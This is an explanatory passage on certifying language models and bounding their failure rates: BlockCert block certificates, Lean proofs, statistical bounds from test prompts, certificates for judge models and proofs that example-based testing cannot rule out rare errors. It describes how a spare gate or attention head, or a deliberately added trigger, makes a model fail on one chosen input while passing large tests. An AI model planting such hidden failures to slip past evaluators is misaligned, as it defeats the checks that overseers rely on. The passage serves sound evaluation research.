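The units also don't match. BlockCert measures ε per token, but a constant for a block normally refers to the whole sequence, because attention mixes tokens. If all 36 tokens of the longest stress prompt are off by ε, the sequence is off by √36 ε = 6ε. This is easy to correct, and small compared with what follows.

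### What Lean checked

Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a mathematical proof. Andric wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt that the bound follows if the blocks satisfy the assumptions. But the blocks in the Lean file are arbitrary functions, so somebody has to put in TinyLlama's numbers to get a bound for that model.

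The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can't tell whether a proved statement is the one its author meant. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which comes with Lean certificates for nine conjectures that a language model settled, makes the same point about its own results. In BlockCert the formal statement is fine. The trouble is with its premises, whose support is much more mixed:

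| Part of the argument | Support for TinyLlama |
|---|---|
| The premises imply the bound | Proof in Lean |
| Block errors εᵢ | Measurements on recorded tokens |
| MLP constants | Computed bounds on a ball of radius 1, for five blocks |
| Attention constants | A formula based on the weights |
| Both trajectories stay inside those balls | None |

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check calculations around a language model. It declares every outside assumption by name, so Lean can list the ones each result depends on. Of the 46 checked items, 17 need no axioms. The rest use only Lean's standard axioms and declared assumptions, such as that certain samples are independent.

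A certificate still depends on its premises being true. One of Koomullil's certificates concerns the vector that a search system computes for a text. This certificate is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the vector further than edits that preserve it. In tests that condition held for 20–30% of short adversarial queries and 98–100% of long paragraphs, although the proof was the same for both.

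In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved the premise about block errors, instead of measuring it, for surrogates that differ from what they replace. These surrogates were sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers train to make a model's internal vectors easier to read. Ladner and Althoff treated the original minus the surrogate as one network and used a verification tool to bound its output over a whole region around a sentence. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that a typical autoencoder error stays below 1 in every coordinate. The gap grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this growth wasn't just due to a loose bound.

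That comes closer to what the theorem requires. But the tools can't yet track a region through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build the region at each layer from the activations of altered sentences they ran through the model, so a new rewording can produce activations outside it.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) avoids the gap by changing the model. Somani removes the normalization from a GPT-2-sized network, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and uses a solver to check the altered network over a declared set of inputs. The proofs apply to the altered network, so what they imply for the original again depends on how well the two agree.

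### The bound for TinyLlama

Andric gives the ingredients of the bound for five blocks:

| Block | Worst error ε, as listed | Attention constant | MLP constant | Block constant L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

Treat these as a model with only five blocks. The error of block 0 then passes through the other four, which contributes

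0.002 × 210,000 × 180,000 × 160,000 × 490,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸

The remaining terms add less than 10¹⁴. When Andric ran a stitched TinyLlama on the stress prompts, the largest deviation in any layer was 2.13. The bound would be even larger with all 22 blocks. Multiplying worst cases layer by layer usually gives a bound that is far too high, and Andric acknowledges that this one is too high by many orders of magnitude.

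Another of Andric's experiments gives an idea of the real magnification. Shrinking the MLP output of block 15 to a third changed the vectors leaving that block by up to 4.26 and the vectors at the end of the model by up to 42.23. That is a factor of about 10 across all the blocks after block 15, while the table lists a factor of 490,000 for block 20 alone. The result also rules out the special case in which the bound is just the sum of the εᵢ, because that case requires that no block magnify a change.

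### Are the constants sound?

A bound of 10¹⁸ is useless in practice, but it could still be true, depending on whether the constants in the table are upper bounds.

The attention constants are doubtful. The weights alone can't determine one, since attention has no finite constant over all inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). For inputs that normalization has limited to some length R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant of one attention head on n tokens is at most

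√3 · v · √(a²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here v is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector, and a is the corresponding factor for the combined query and key matrices. The bound also depends on the number of tokens and the length of the vectors. Castin and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and BERT a quantity no larger than aR² is around 100 to 1,000. The bound for a single head on a prompt of 36 tokens is therefore at least 1,000 to 10,000 times v.

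Andric's constants for whole attention layers are between 100 and 570. Andric says they come from the spectral norms (the largest stretching factors) of the weight matrices, but doesn't give the formula. If the formula simply multiplies the norms of the value and output matrices, it would be right only if the attention weights were fixed, and they change with the input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound with a separate term for this change, which grows with the square of the input's size and shrinks when each token attends almost entirely to one other. These theoretical bounds may be loose, so 570 may still be high enough for TinyLlama, but nothing shows that it is.

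The formula for a whole block has a gap too. Andric uses

L = (1 + attention constant) × MLP constant

The first factor includes a 1 because a block adds the attention output to the old vector instead of replacing it. The block adds the MLP output in the same way, so the second factor should also include a 1, unless the MLP constant already accounts for the old vector. This follows from the usual rules for sums and compositions, which Newhouse and colleagues apply to transformers in this way. With MLP constants above 1,000, leaving out the second 1 changes L by less than 0.1%. The omission matters if someone deletes an MLP, as Andric does in one experiment, because the MLP constant is then 0 and the formula gives L = 0 for a block that still passes its input on.

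Andric computed the MLP constants with auto-LiRPA, a library for the linear relaxation method, on a ball of radius 1. Such a constant applies only to pairs of points inside the ball. The paper doesn't give the ball's centre. If the centre is one recorded vector, the constant covers one token, and the 251 stress tokens would need 251 balls per block.

Even with a ball around every recorded vector, the stitched model's vectors would have to stay within distance 1 of the original's. In the layer with the largest deviations, the average was 2.03, and no deviation in any layer exceeded 2.13, so at least nine in ten tokens in that layer were more than 1 away. Unless that was the last layer, the next block received vectors outside the ball for most tokens. The comparison is rough, because normalization rescales the vectors before the MLP receives them, and Andric doesn't report the deviation after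 rescaling. Radius 1 also looks too small for the edit to block 15, which starts with a change of 4.26.

Two nearly identical inputs can also round in opposite directions, and their outputs may then differ by more than L times the difference between the inputs. The theorem is about exact functions, so it would need an extra rounding term to apply to a program. One could usually ignore that term, but in these experiments all of the error comes from rounding.

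### The worst errors don't fit the coverage

Some of the listed errors also conflict with BlockCert's coverage figures. If the threshold τ is 0.01, as in Andric's example, then block 5's listed worst error of 0.0066 means that every token passes and coverage must be exactly 1, but Andric reports about 0.95.

For block 15, Andric reports a mean error of 0.0238 and a coverage of 0.955 on the stress prompts. The tokens that pass each have an error of at most 0.01, so together they contribute at most 0.955 × 0.01, or about 0.0096, to the mean. The other 4.5% of tokens must contribute at least the remaining 0.0142, so their average error is at least 0.0142/0.045, or about 0.32. The worst error must be at least that large, but the table lists it as 0.024.

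The figures are compatible only if Andric used different thresholds for different blocks. Block 5 can have a coverage below 1 only if the threshold τ is below 0.0066. In block 15, the mean error is 0.0238 and no error is above about 0.024, so nearly every token's error must be close to 0.024, and 95.5% of tokens can pass only if τ is close to 0.024 too.

A mix-up in the table is a likelier explanation. For blocks 5 and 15, the "worst" errors in the table match, after rounding, the mean errors that Andric reports for the same blocks in an experiment with changed prompts. Block 10 has a smaller discrepancy. The table lists an error of 0.011, above the threshold, while the text gives 0.0096, which is consistent with the coverage of 1.0 it reports. The paper also reports block 15's coverage of 0.945 for the default prompts in one passage and for the stress prompts in another.

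Most of the middle blocks have coverage of about 0.955, which may mean that one token fails in each prompt. The default prompts have 21 to 24 tokens each, and one failure per prompt would give coverage of 86/90, or 0.956. Andric found that block 15's errors are concentrated on a few tokens with relatively large key and value vectors. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so a token with a very large vector could fail an absolute threshold of 0.01 even though its relative error is tiny. If so, dividing each error by the length of the vector would give a more informative certificate.

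None of this changes the bound much, since even a thirteenfold increase in one ε is small compared with 10¹⁸. Every certificate includes ε for block 5, so anyone who has the certificates can settle the question by looking it up and can then recompute it from the saved vectors.

### What the record is good for

A replayable certificate lets other people check a reported measurement without trusting the person who made it. On a MacBook, extracting five TinyLlama blocks on the ten stress prompts took about 30 seconds, and replaying the full stitched model took about 16, so a team could rerun the check after every change of hardware or software library. A jump in the errors would show that the change had altered the model's computation.

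*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about compressed models, publishes its results with hashes recorded when the runs finished, so readers can check whether the released copy matches the original output. A hash contains no date, so it shows that a file existed by a certain day only if someone had published the hash by then.

Hashes also can't show that the recording was honest. Liu (2026) makes this point in *Auditability Is Not One Property* about logs of game-playing agents, which Liu protected with hashes and replayed exactly. If someone invented both the inputs and the outputs of a block, BlockCert's hashes would still match. For an open model like TinyLlama, anyone can check the recording by running the original model on the same prompts and comparing the vectors. If only the developer can run the model, outsiders have to trust the developer.

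Liu's agents also show how little a correct record may imply about new inputs. The replay checks passed, and the rules Liu extracted from different agents' logs overlapped substantially. But on fresh states, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Andric also uses certificates to document deliberate changes to a model. The unedited TinyLlama refused none of 12 harmful requests. With the MLP output of block 15 scaled to 0.33, it refused 3 of them and still answered all 12 harmless requests. At 0.25 it refused only 2 harmful requests, and with the MLP output removed it refused 4 but got one harmless request wrong. A certificate lets others reproduce these counts and the method behind them, in which a program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It doesn't make 3 out of 12 a reliable estimate of the refusal rate,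 or a phrase search a good test of refusal.

The prompts are fixed lists, not a random sample, although the paper calls them a "prompt distribution" in places. Andric designed the stress prompts by hand. The paper states that the certificates "say nothing about unseen inputs or arbitrary distribution shift".

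## What does a random sample of prompts say about other prompts like them?

A tester who draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, instead of choosing them by hand as Andric did, can also conclude something about untested prompts. How much the tester can conclude depends on the number of draws, whether they were independent, and what the tester did with the results before calculating the bound.

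### No failures in n prompts

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts in some distribution. One random prompt misses the failures with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all miss them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual convention is to rule out every p for which a clean result would have had a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

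p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n prompts without a failure. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended using 3/n when n is above 30, for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

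| Random prompts, none failing | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes four random prompts may be excellent, but four prompts are too few to rule out that it fails half the time.

These bounds don't apply to hand-picked prompts. The derivation assumes that each prompt had probability p of hitting a failure, and a prompt that somebody chose has no such probability. If a tester picks only short, ordinary questions that the model always gets right, the chance of seeing no failures is 100%, whatever p is. Andric's four default prompts therefore don't show that the failure rate is below 53%, and splitting them into 90 tokens doesn't change that.

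Public benchmarks raise the same problem. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The bound is correct for 520 independent draws, but people compiled the list, and nobody can say exactly which distribution it represents.

### When some prompts fail

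The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to k failures. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n prompts fail. When k = 0, the left-hand side reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. Statistical software gives the answer directly as the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

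One failure in 300 prompts raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. One failure in a small sample raises it much more. TinyLlama's block 15 fell short of the coverage threshold on one of Andric's ten stress prompts. If those prompts had been drawn at random, the bound on the share of prompts where the block falls short would be 39%.

Many papers instead report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the upper end of this interval is about 3.7/n, so two bounds from the same data can differ by almost a quarter.

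The textbook confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this interval shrinks to nothing as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1. After four prompts without a failure, it would put the failure rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

### Chance in the prompt and chance in the reply

If the software picks tokens at random, the reply is random as well as the prompt. When the tester draws a new prompt for each test and generates one reply to it, the bounds above still hold, but they apply to the failure rate averaged over both prompts and replies.

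Models with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. One model might give a bad reply 1% of the time to every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A test with one reply per prompt can't distinguish these models. A user who asks the first model the same thing 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

Kaur found an example of the confusion this can cause in the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported a harmful reply for four of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The failure rate per reply, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown.

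Wadhwa and colleagues use a program called BEAVER to prove bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt is acceptable. The bounds are the same on every run, so only the choice of prompts is left to chance. They call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 90%, which means that more than one reply in ten breaks the rule. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts, counted the risky ones and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts that are risky.

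The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 42% risky prompts for every task, but the detailed results support this only for privacy, where a reply broke the rule if it contained one of 3,294 real email addresses. The lowest figure among the five models was 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic language, the latter for the smallest model.

These are lower limits, because prompts that BEAVER can't settle count as not risky. For that smallest model, Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and couldn't settle the other 104. The true share of risky prompts in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 53%, and sampling error adds further uncertainty about prompts outside the sample. The proofs also cover only replies of up to 16 or 32 tokens, generated with the model's unmodified probabilities.

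The statistical step may not have been necessary, because each distribution is small enough to check in full. Each combines 32 or 50 requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts (instructions that the model reads before the request), which makes at most 10,000 combinations. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 in under 25 minutes, so at that speed they could have checked all 10,000 in about 14 hours.

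### Proving that a bad reply is possible

When the prompt is fixed, only the reply is random. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study how likely a harmful reply is when sampling finds none. In one experiment, they generated replies totaling 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. None was harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from 0 to 4.9%. Because the interval includes 0, the result doesn't establish whether the model can produce a harmful reply at all.

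Their method spends the same 1,000 tokens on a search:

1. Start with an empty reply and list the most probable next tokens, with their probabilities.
2. Choose which partial reply to extend next, preferring those with a high probability and those whose activations resemble the activations of known harmful replies.
3. When a partial reply is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.

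The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, because it adds up the exact probabilities of different harmful replies. If the activations guide the search poorly, it finds fewer harmful replies, and the bound is lower but still valid.

For that prompt, the bound was about 0.0000006. If this were the true probability, a tester would need to sample about 1.7 million replies on average to see a harmful one. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the bounds on another prompt never exceeded 0.00000000000003.

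Such a bound proves that a harmful reply is possible, but it can't show that one is rare. For the Llama prompt, the true probability of a harmful reply could be between 0.0000006 and 0.049, a range of almost five orders of magnitude. In these experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so even a refusal that mentioned one would count.

### What "the distribution" is in practice

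Testers usually get a distribution in one of three ways.

A template is a fixed text with gaps that a program fills at random from lists. Wadhwa and colleagues' combinations of requests and system prompts work this way.

A prompt generator is usually another language model that writes the test prompts. The prompts are then drawn from whatever distribution that model produces with its given instructions and settings. A hundred separate runs give a hundred independent prompts, but a single run that lists a hundred prompts doesn't, because the earlier prompts are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones.

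A random sample from last month's usage log supports conclusions about the prompts people sent that month. The sampling unit also matters, because drawing messages at random gives heavy users more weight than drawing users first and then one message from each.

In Lumos, a language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed, the programmer writes the distribution explicitly as a program. The programmer supplies a graph whose nodes contain pieces of text, assigns weights to the possible choices, and writes a template that turns a randomly chosen part of the graph into a prompt. The program rescales the weights into probabilities, so weights of 1, 1 and 2 become 25%, 25% and 50%. It then draws the test prompts independently.

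One example tests whether a model stays safe over a whole conversation. It uses a graph in which each node is a question meant to elicit a harmful answer, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The questions in each conversation follow a random path through the graph, with no repeats.

The failure rate can depend considerably on how the program chooses a path through the graph, even when the possible conversations are the same. Suppose a graph has four questions, A, B, C and D, with edges only between A and each of the others, and each conversation has two questions. The possible paths are AB, AC, AD, BA, CA and DA. Suppose also that the model fails exactly when A comes first. If all six paths are equally likely, the failure rate is 50%. If the program picks the first question uniformly and then a random neighbour, A comes first a quarter of the time, so the failure rate is 25%.

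Each conversation counts as one draw, however many questions it contains. Kaur likewise argues that when a human tester adapts each attack to the previous reply, a hundred attacks in a row are one trial, and an independent second trial has to start from scratch.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, as a driving assistant. In their scenarios with right turns in the rain, its responses were wrong and unsafe with a probability of at least 90%. Anyone who doubts that these scenarios resemble real driving can read the program that defines them, change it and run the test again, but the 90% bound applies only to the original program.

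### Why 25 paraphrases don't count as 25 prompts

Suppose a tester writes 25 versions of each of 40 questions and runs all 1,000 prompts without a failure. The zero-failure formula for n = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but it assumes the prompts were drawn independently. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, 24 of the 25 give no new information, and the tester has only 40 independent results.

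Statisticians describe the cases in between with the intra-class correlation ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Here each question with its paraphrases is a group. With n prompts in groups of m, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the 1,000 prompts in groups of 25, this gives:

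| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 | 40 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by 70%. Repeated replies to the same prompt also reduce it. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between them. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave about as much information as 407 independent ones, which makes a confidence interval about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if all the answers were independent. *GYROval* (2026) recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

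Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the Clopper–Pearson formula. That formula requires a whole number of independent draws, while n_eff only corrects the variance of an average. A test with no failures also gives no variation from which to estimate the correlation ρ. Kaur recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly.

A simpler solution is to count questions instead of prompts. If the 40 questions are independent random draws, and a question fails when any of its 25 versions fails, a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the share of failing questions. The failure rate for single prompts can't be higher than that share, so the bound covers it too. This bound is 24 times the 0.3% that the tester might have reported.

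Whether prompts count as independent depends on the claim. Wadhwa and colleagues' 300 privacy prompts use 50 different requests, about six prompts for each. Their interval is valid because the claim concerns those 50 requests in random combinations. For a claim about privacy requests in general, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 than to 300.

### Choosing the winner on the test data

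Suppose a developer tries 20 system prompts on the same 300 random test prompts and keeps one that produced no failures. The simple 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.994%. But if every version has a true failure rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures on the test. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The developer would then publish a false bound 63% of the time, using a method that is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

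The same thing happens when a developer chooses a threshold or a judge (a language model that labels other models' replies) by its score on the test data. Reusing one test set across releases is also a form of selection.

The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of several bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. With K candidates, the developer therefore allows each an error of 0.05/K, and all K bounds hold together with 95% confidence, including the bound for the winner. The failures don't have to be unrelated. After n prompts without a failure, the corrected bound is

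1 − (0.05/K)^(1/n) ≈ (3 + ln K)/n

| Candidates tried | Bound after 300 prompts with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% |

The error margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, because it depends on the logarithm of K. But K has to count every candidate that could have been chosen, including those the developer discarded and forgot.

The correction also applies when a tester reports many bounds at once. For all 50 of Chen and colleagues' bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, each would need 99.98% confidence.

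The developer can also choose a winner on one sample and test it on a fresh one. With 600 prompts, the developer can use 300 to choose and 300 to test, and if the winner makes no errors on the second half, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.994%. With 20 candidates, the union bound on all 600 prompts gives the same figure, because 0.05/20 equals 0.05². If the winner makes no errors in either case, the fresh sample gives a tighter bound than the union bound when there are more than 20 candidates and a looser one when there are fewer.

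A threshold that can take any value has infinitely many settings, so the union bound doesn't apply directly. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) solve this for classifiers in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. They draw random inputs and record the classifier's confidence on each one, along with the distance to the nearest input that changes its answer. They can then look for a pair of thresholds such that no sampled input has confidence above one and distance below the other.

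Their theorem guarantees that such inputs are rare in the whole distribution, and it holds for every pair of thresholds at once, including a pair chosen after seeing the data. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, their formula requires about 6,300 inputs, compared with 299 for a pair fixed in advance. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input dimensions. The guarantee does depend on reliable distances, and an attack that misses the nearest such input will overestimate them.

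### Certificates for judges

Fine-tuning a judge is an extreme case of selection, because it chooses among an enormous number of possible judges. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) nevertheless use the same labelled examples to train a judge and to bound its error rate.

The union bound splits the 5% error equally among the candidates. A PAC-Bayes bound can split it unequally, as long as someone fixes the shares before seeing the data. Lamb and colleagues base each share on description length. A judge described in b bits gets a share of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, so b · ln 2 replaces ln K in the bound. Choosing the best of K training configurations adds log₂ K bits to the description, rounded up, which is 5 bits for 20 configurations.

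The description covers only what fine-tuning changed, since the original judge was fixed in advance. In the most compact version, the changes to a judge with 8 billion parameters take 80 bits, made up of 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scaling factor.

On BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labelled prompt–reply pairs, this method certified error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge, at 95% confidence. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, needed 800,000 to 28 million bits, or at least 2.7 bits per example. Its judges' error rates in testing were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but the certified upper bound on their error rates was 100%.

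Reusing the data makes the bound much looser when the sample is small. For a judge with an 80-bit description that gets 15% of 792 examples wrong, the formula gives an upper bound of about a third on its error rate. If the same judge got 15% wrong on 300 fresh random examples, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 19%. Lamb and colleagues defend reuse by arguing that labelled safety data are scarce and that every example set aside for testing is lost to training.

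They also list what has to stay the same between certification and use:

- the weights of the model that writes the replies
- the method and settings for picking its tokens
- its system prompt
- the distribution of prompts

The distribution may include attacks and long conversations, as long as the certification examples come from the same distribution. If any of the four items changes, someone has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution. A company that rewrites its chatbot's system prompt therefore needs a new certificate for the judge that monitors the chatbot, even if the judge hasn't changed.

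## Why can a model pass a very large test and still fail?

A random sample without failures lowers the upper bound on a model's failure rate, but never to zero. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but the developer of a program that checks bank transfers would rather know that it never makes a mistake. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved that, for two broad kinds of model, no short list of test cases can guarantee this, however carefully it is chosen. If the model has room for even one component more than the task needs, the list may have to contain every possible input.

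### Certifying a model with examples

Suppose a tester can look up the right output for any input and knows what kind of model is under test, for example how many parts it has, but can't look inside it. A list S of test inputs settles the matter if every model of that kind that is right on S is right everywhere:

for every model h in H, if h(x) = f(x) for all x in S, then h(x) = f(x) for all x in X

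Here f gives the right outputs, X is the set of all possible inputs, and H, the hypothesis class, contains every model that might be under test. Such a list is called a certificate by examples, or a certifying list for short.

Its length depends heavily on H. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis work out one case exactly. The task is to read a string of 0s and 1s and answer "yes" if exactly one digit is a 1 or if all of them are. The models are small circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For strings of sixteen digits, two gates are enough. One gate outputs 1 if the string contains at least two 1s, and the other answers "yes" if

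(number of 1s) − 15 × (output of the other gate) ≥ 1

If the tester knows the circuit has at most two gates, 154 test strings are enough, namely those with zero, one, two, fifteen or sixteen 1s. Any such circuit that gets these right also gets the other 65,382 strings right. If the circuit may have three gates, the tester has to try all 65,536.

### One extra gate, one extra attention head

A third gate can recognize any single string. It adds the digits at the positions where that string has a 1, subtracts the digits where it has a 0, and outputs 1 only if the total reaches the number of 1s in the string. If this gate feeds into the output gate with a large enough weight, it overrides the other inputs when it outputs 1. The circuit then gives the wrong answer on that string and the right answer on all others.

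For each of the 65,536 strings, there is a circuit that errs only on that string. Testing a string detects only the circuit that errs on it, so a test that leaves out even one string lets a wrong circuit pass.

The general rule, called the disjoint-disagreement principle, is that if H contains N wrong models and no two of them err on the same input, a certifying list needs at least N inputs. Each test can rule out at most one of the N models, so after fewer than N tests, at least one wrong model has passed every test, as a correct model would.

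Each wrong model can also err on a whole block of inputs. Grouping n-digit binary inputs by their first t digits gives 2ᵗ blocks, and one extra gate can force a wrong answer somewhere in any chosen block. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that this holds for every function that a threshold circuit with at least two layers can compute. If the model may have one spare gate, a certifying list needs at least 2ᵗ inputs for any t up to n.

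They prove the same for a simplified transformer in which each attention head averages only the positions with the highest score. This requires one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the vector at each position. To detect a pattern, the head gives a score of 2 to every digit that breaks the pattern, 1 to every digit that fits it and 0 to digits that don't matter. If any digit breaks the pattern, the head attends only to the digits that break it and outputs 0. Otherwise it attends to the fitting digits and outputs 1, which overrides the model's answer. Real language models use softmax attention, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, but one spare head is a very small fraction of the heads they have.

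The theorems apply only to testers who look at just the model's outputs. By reading the weights, Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for tiny transformers with far less computation than running every input would take.

### Why 99% is cheap and the last errors are not

The picture changes if the tester accepts a fixed share ε of wrong inputs. By the union bound, a random list of about

(3 + ln K)/ε

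inputs will, with 95% probability, expose every model in H that errs on more than a share ε of inputs, where K is the number of models in H. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear at all, and in the classes that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis study, ln K grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

But even a small error rate means many errors when the set of possible inputs is enormous. With inputs of 100 binary digits, a model that errs on 1% of them is wrong on about 10²⁸ inputs. If the tester wants at most 1,000 wrong inputs, then by the block argument the list needs at least 2⁸⁹ examples, or about 6 × 10²⁶. A tester may therefore be able to establish that a model is at least 99% correct but have no practical way to establish that it makes at most 1,000 errors, even though both standards sound only slightly weaker than perfection.

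### 450 models that learned to check addition

These theorems concern the worst models in a class, which someone has to build deliberately and ordinary training might never produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training makes certification easier in general, but they ran an experiment that bears on the question.

Researchers trained 450 small transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They trained 150 models each for numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits. During training, the models also received the carries and intermediate sums. A model counted as finished only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. At 10 bits, the two checks contained 480,000 examples.

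Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then ran every finished model on a much larger test set. For each pair of numbers, the set included the correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit flipped.

| Bits | Test examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median number of errors in those models | Fewest examples that expose them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
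| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

These models are very accurate by ordinary standards. The worst one at 10 bits failed on 29 of 3.1 million examples, or fewer than 1 in 100,000.

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made an error on the same test example. The tenth model would therefore have passed a test made up of every error from the other nine. Ten examples, one error from each model, are enough to catch all ten, but choosing them requires already knowing where the errors are. A tester who draws examples at random needs 3,010,601, almost 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten.

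One model, which made a single error, accounts for most of that number. Finding one particular example with 95% probability requires testing 95% of the set. A model with the median five errors would require about 1.4 million examples.

So the reply about training is partly right. Nobody planted these errors, and 395 of the 450 models made none on the test. The errors also followed a pattern. At 10 bits, a third of the test set (the correct sums and the flips of the three highest bits) contained 90% of the inputs on which any model erred. A tester who knows how training tends to fail can therefore search more efficiently, although one of the 12-bit models had no errors in the corresponding subset.

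However, training did produce models that each fail in a different place, and such models make certifying lists long. Three input lengths, with 150 models at each, are too few to tell whether the number of such models grows as fast with input length as it does in the theorem. The rise from 1 to 44 may also reflect the training budget. Each model trained for at most 80,000 steps, enough to go through the 8-bit training examples 89 times but to cover only a quarter of the 12-bit ones.

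The reply doesn't help at all if someone adds a trigger to a model on purpose.

### Three in 10,000, a billion times

Rare errors matter more when a model answers many queries. After 10,000 random prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the test can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a failure rate of one in a million. Such a model fails once a day on average, and has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

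A tester would need about three billion random prompts without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one expected failure per billion queries. People send language models billions of queries a day, so the test would be about as large as a day of real use.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the software fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted failure rate makes the test ten times longer.

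Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a tester can run many prompts in parallel without waiting for users to type them. But a person or an automated grader has to judge every reply.

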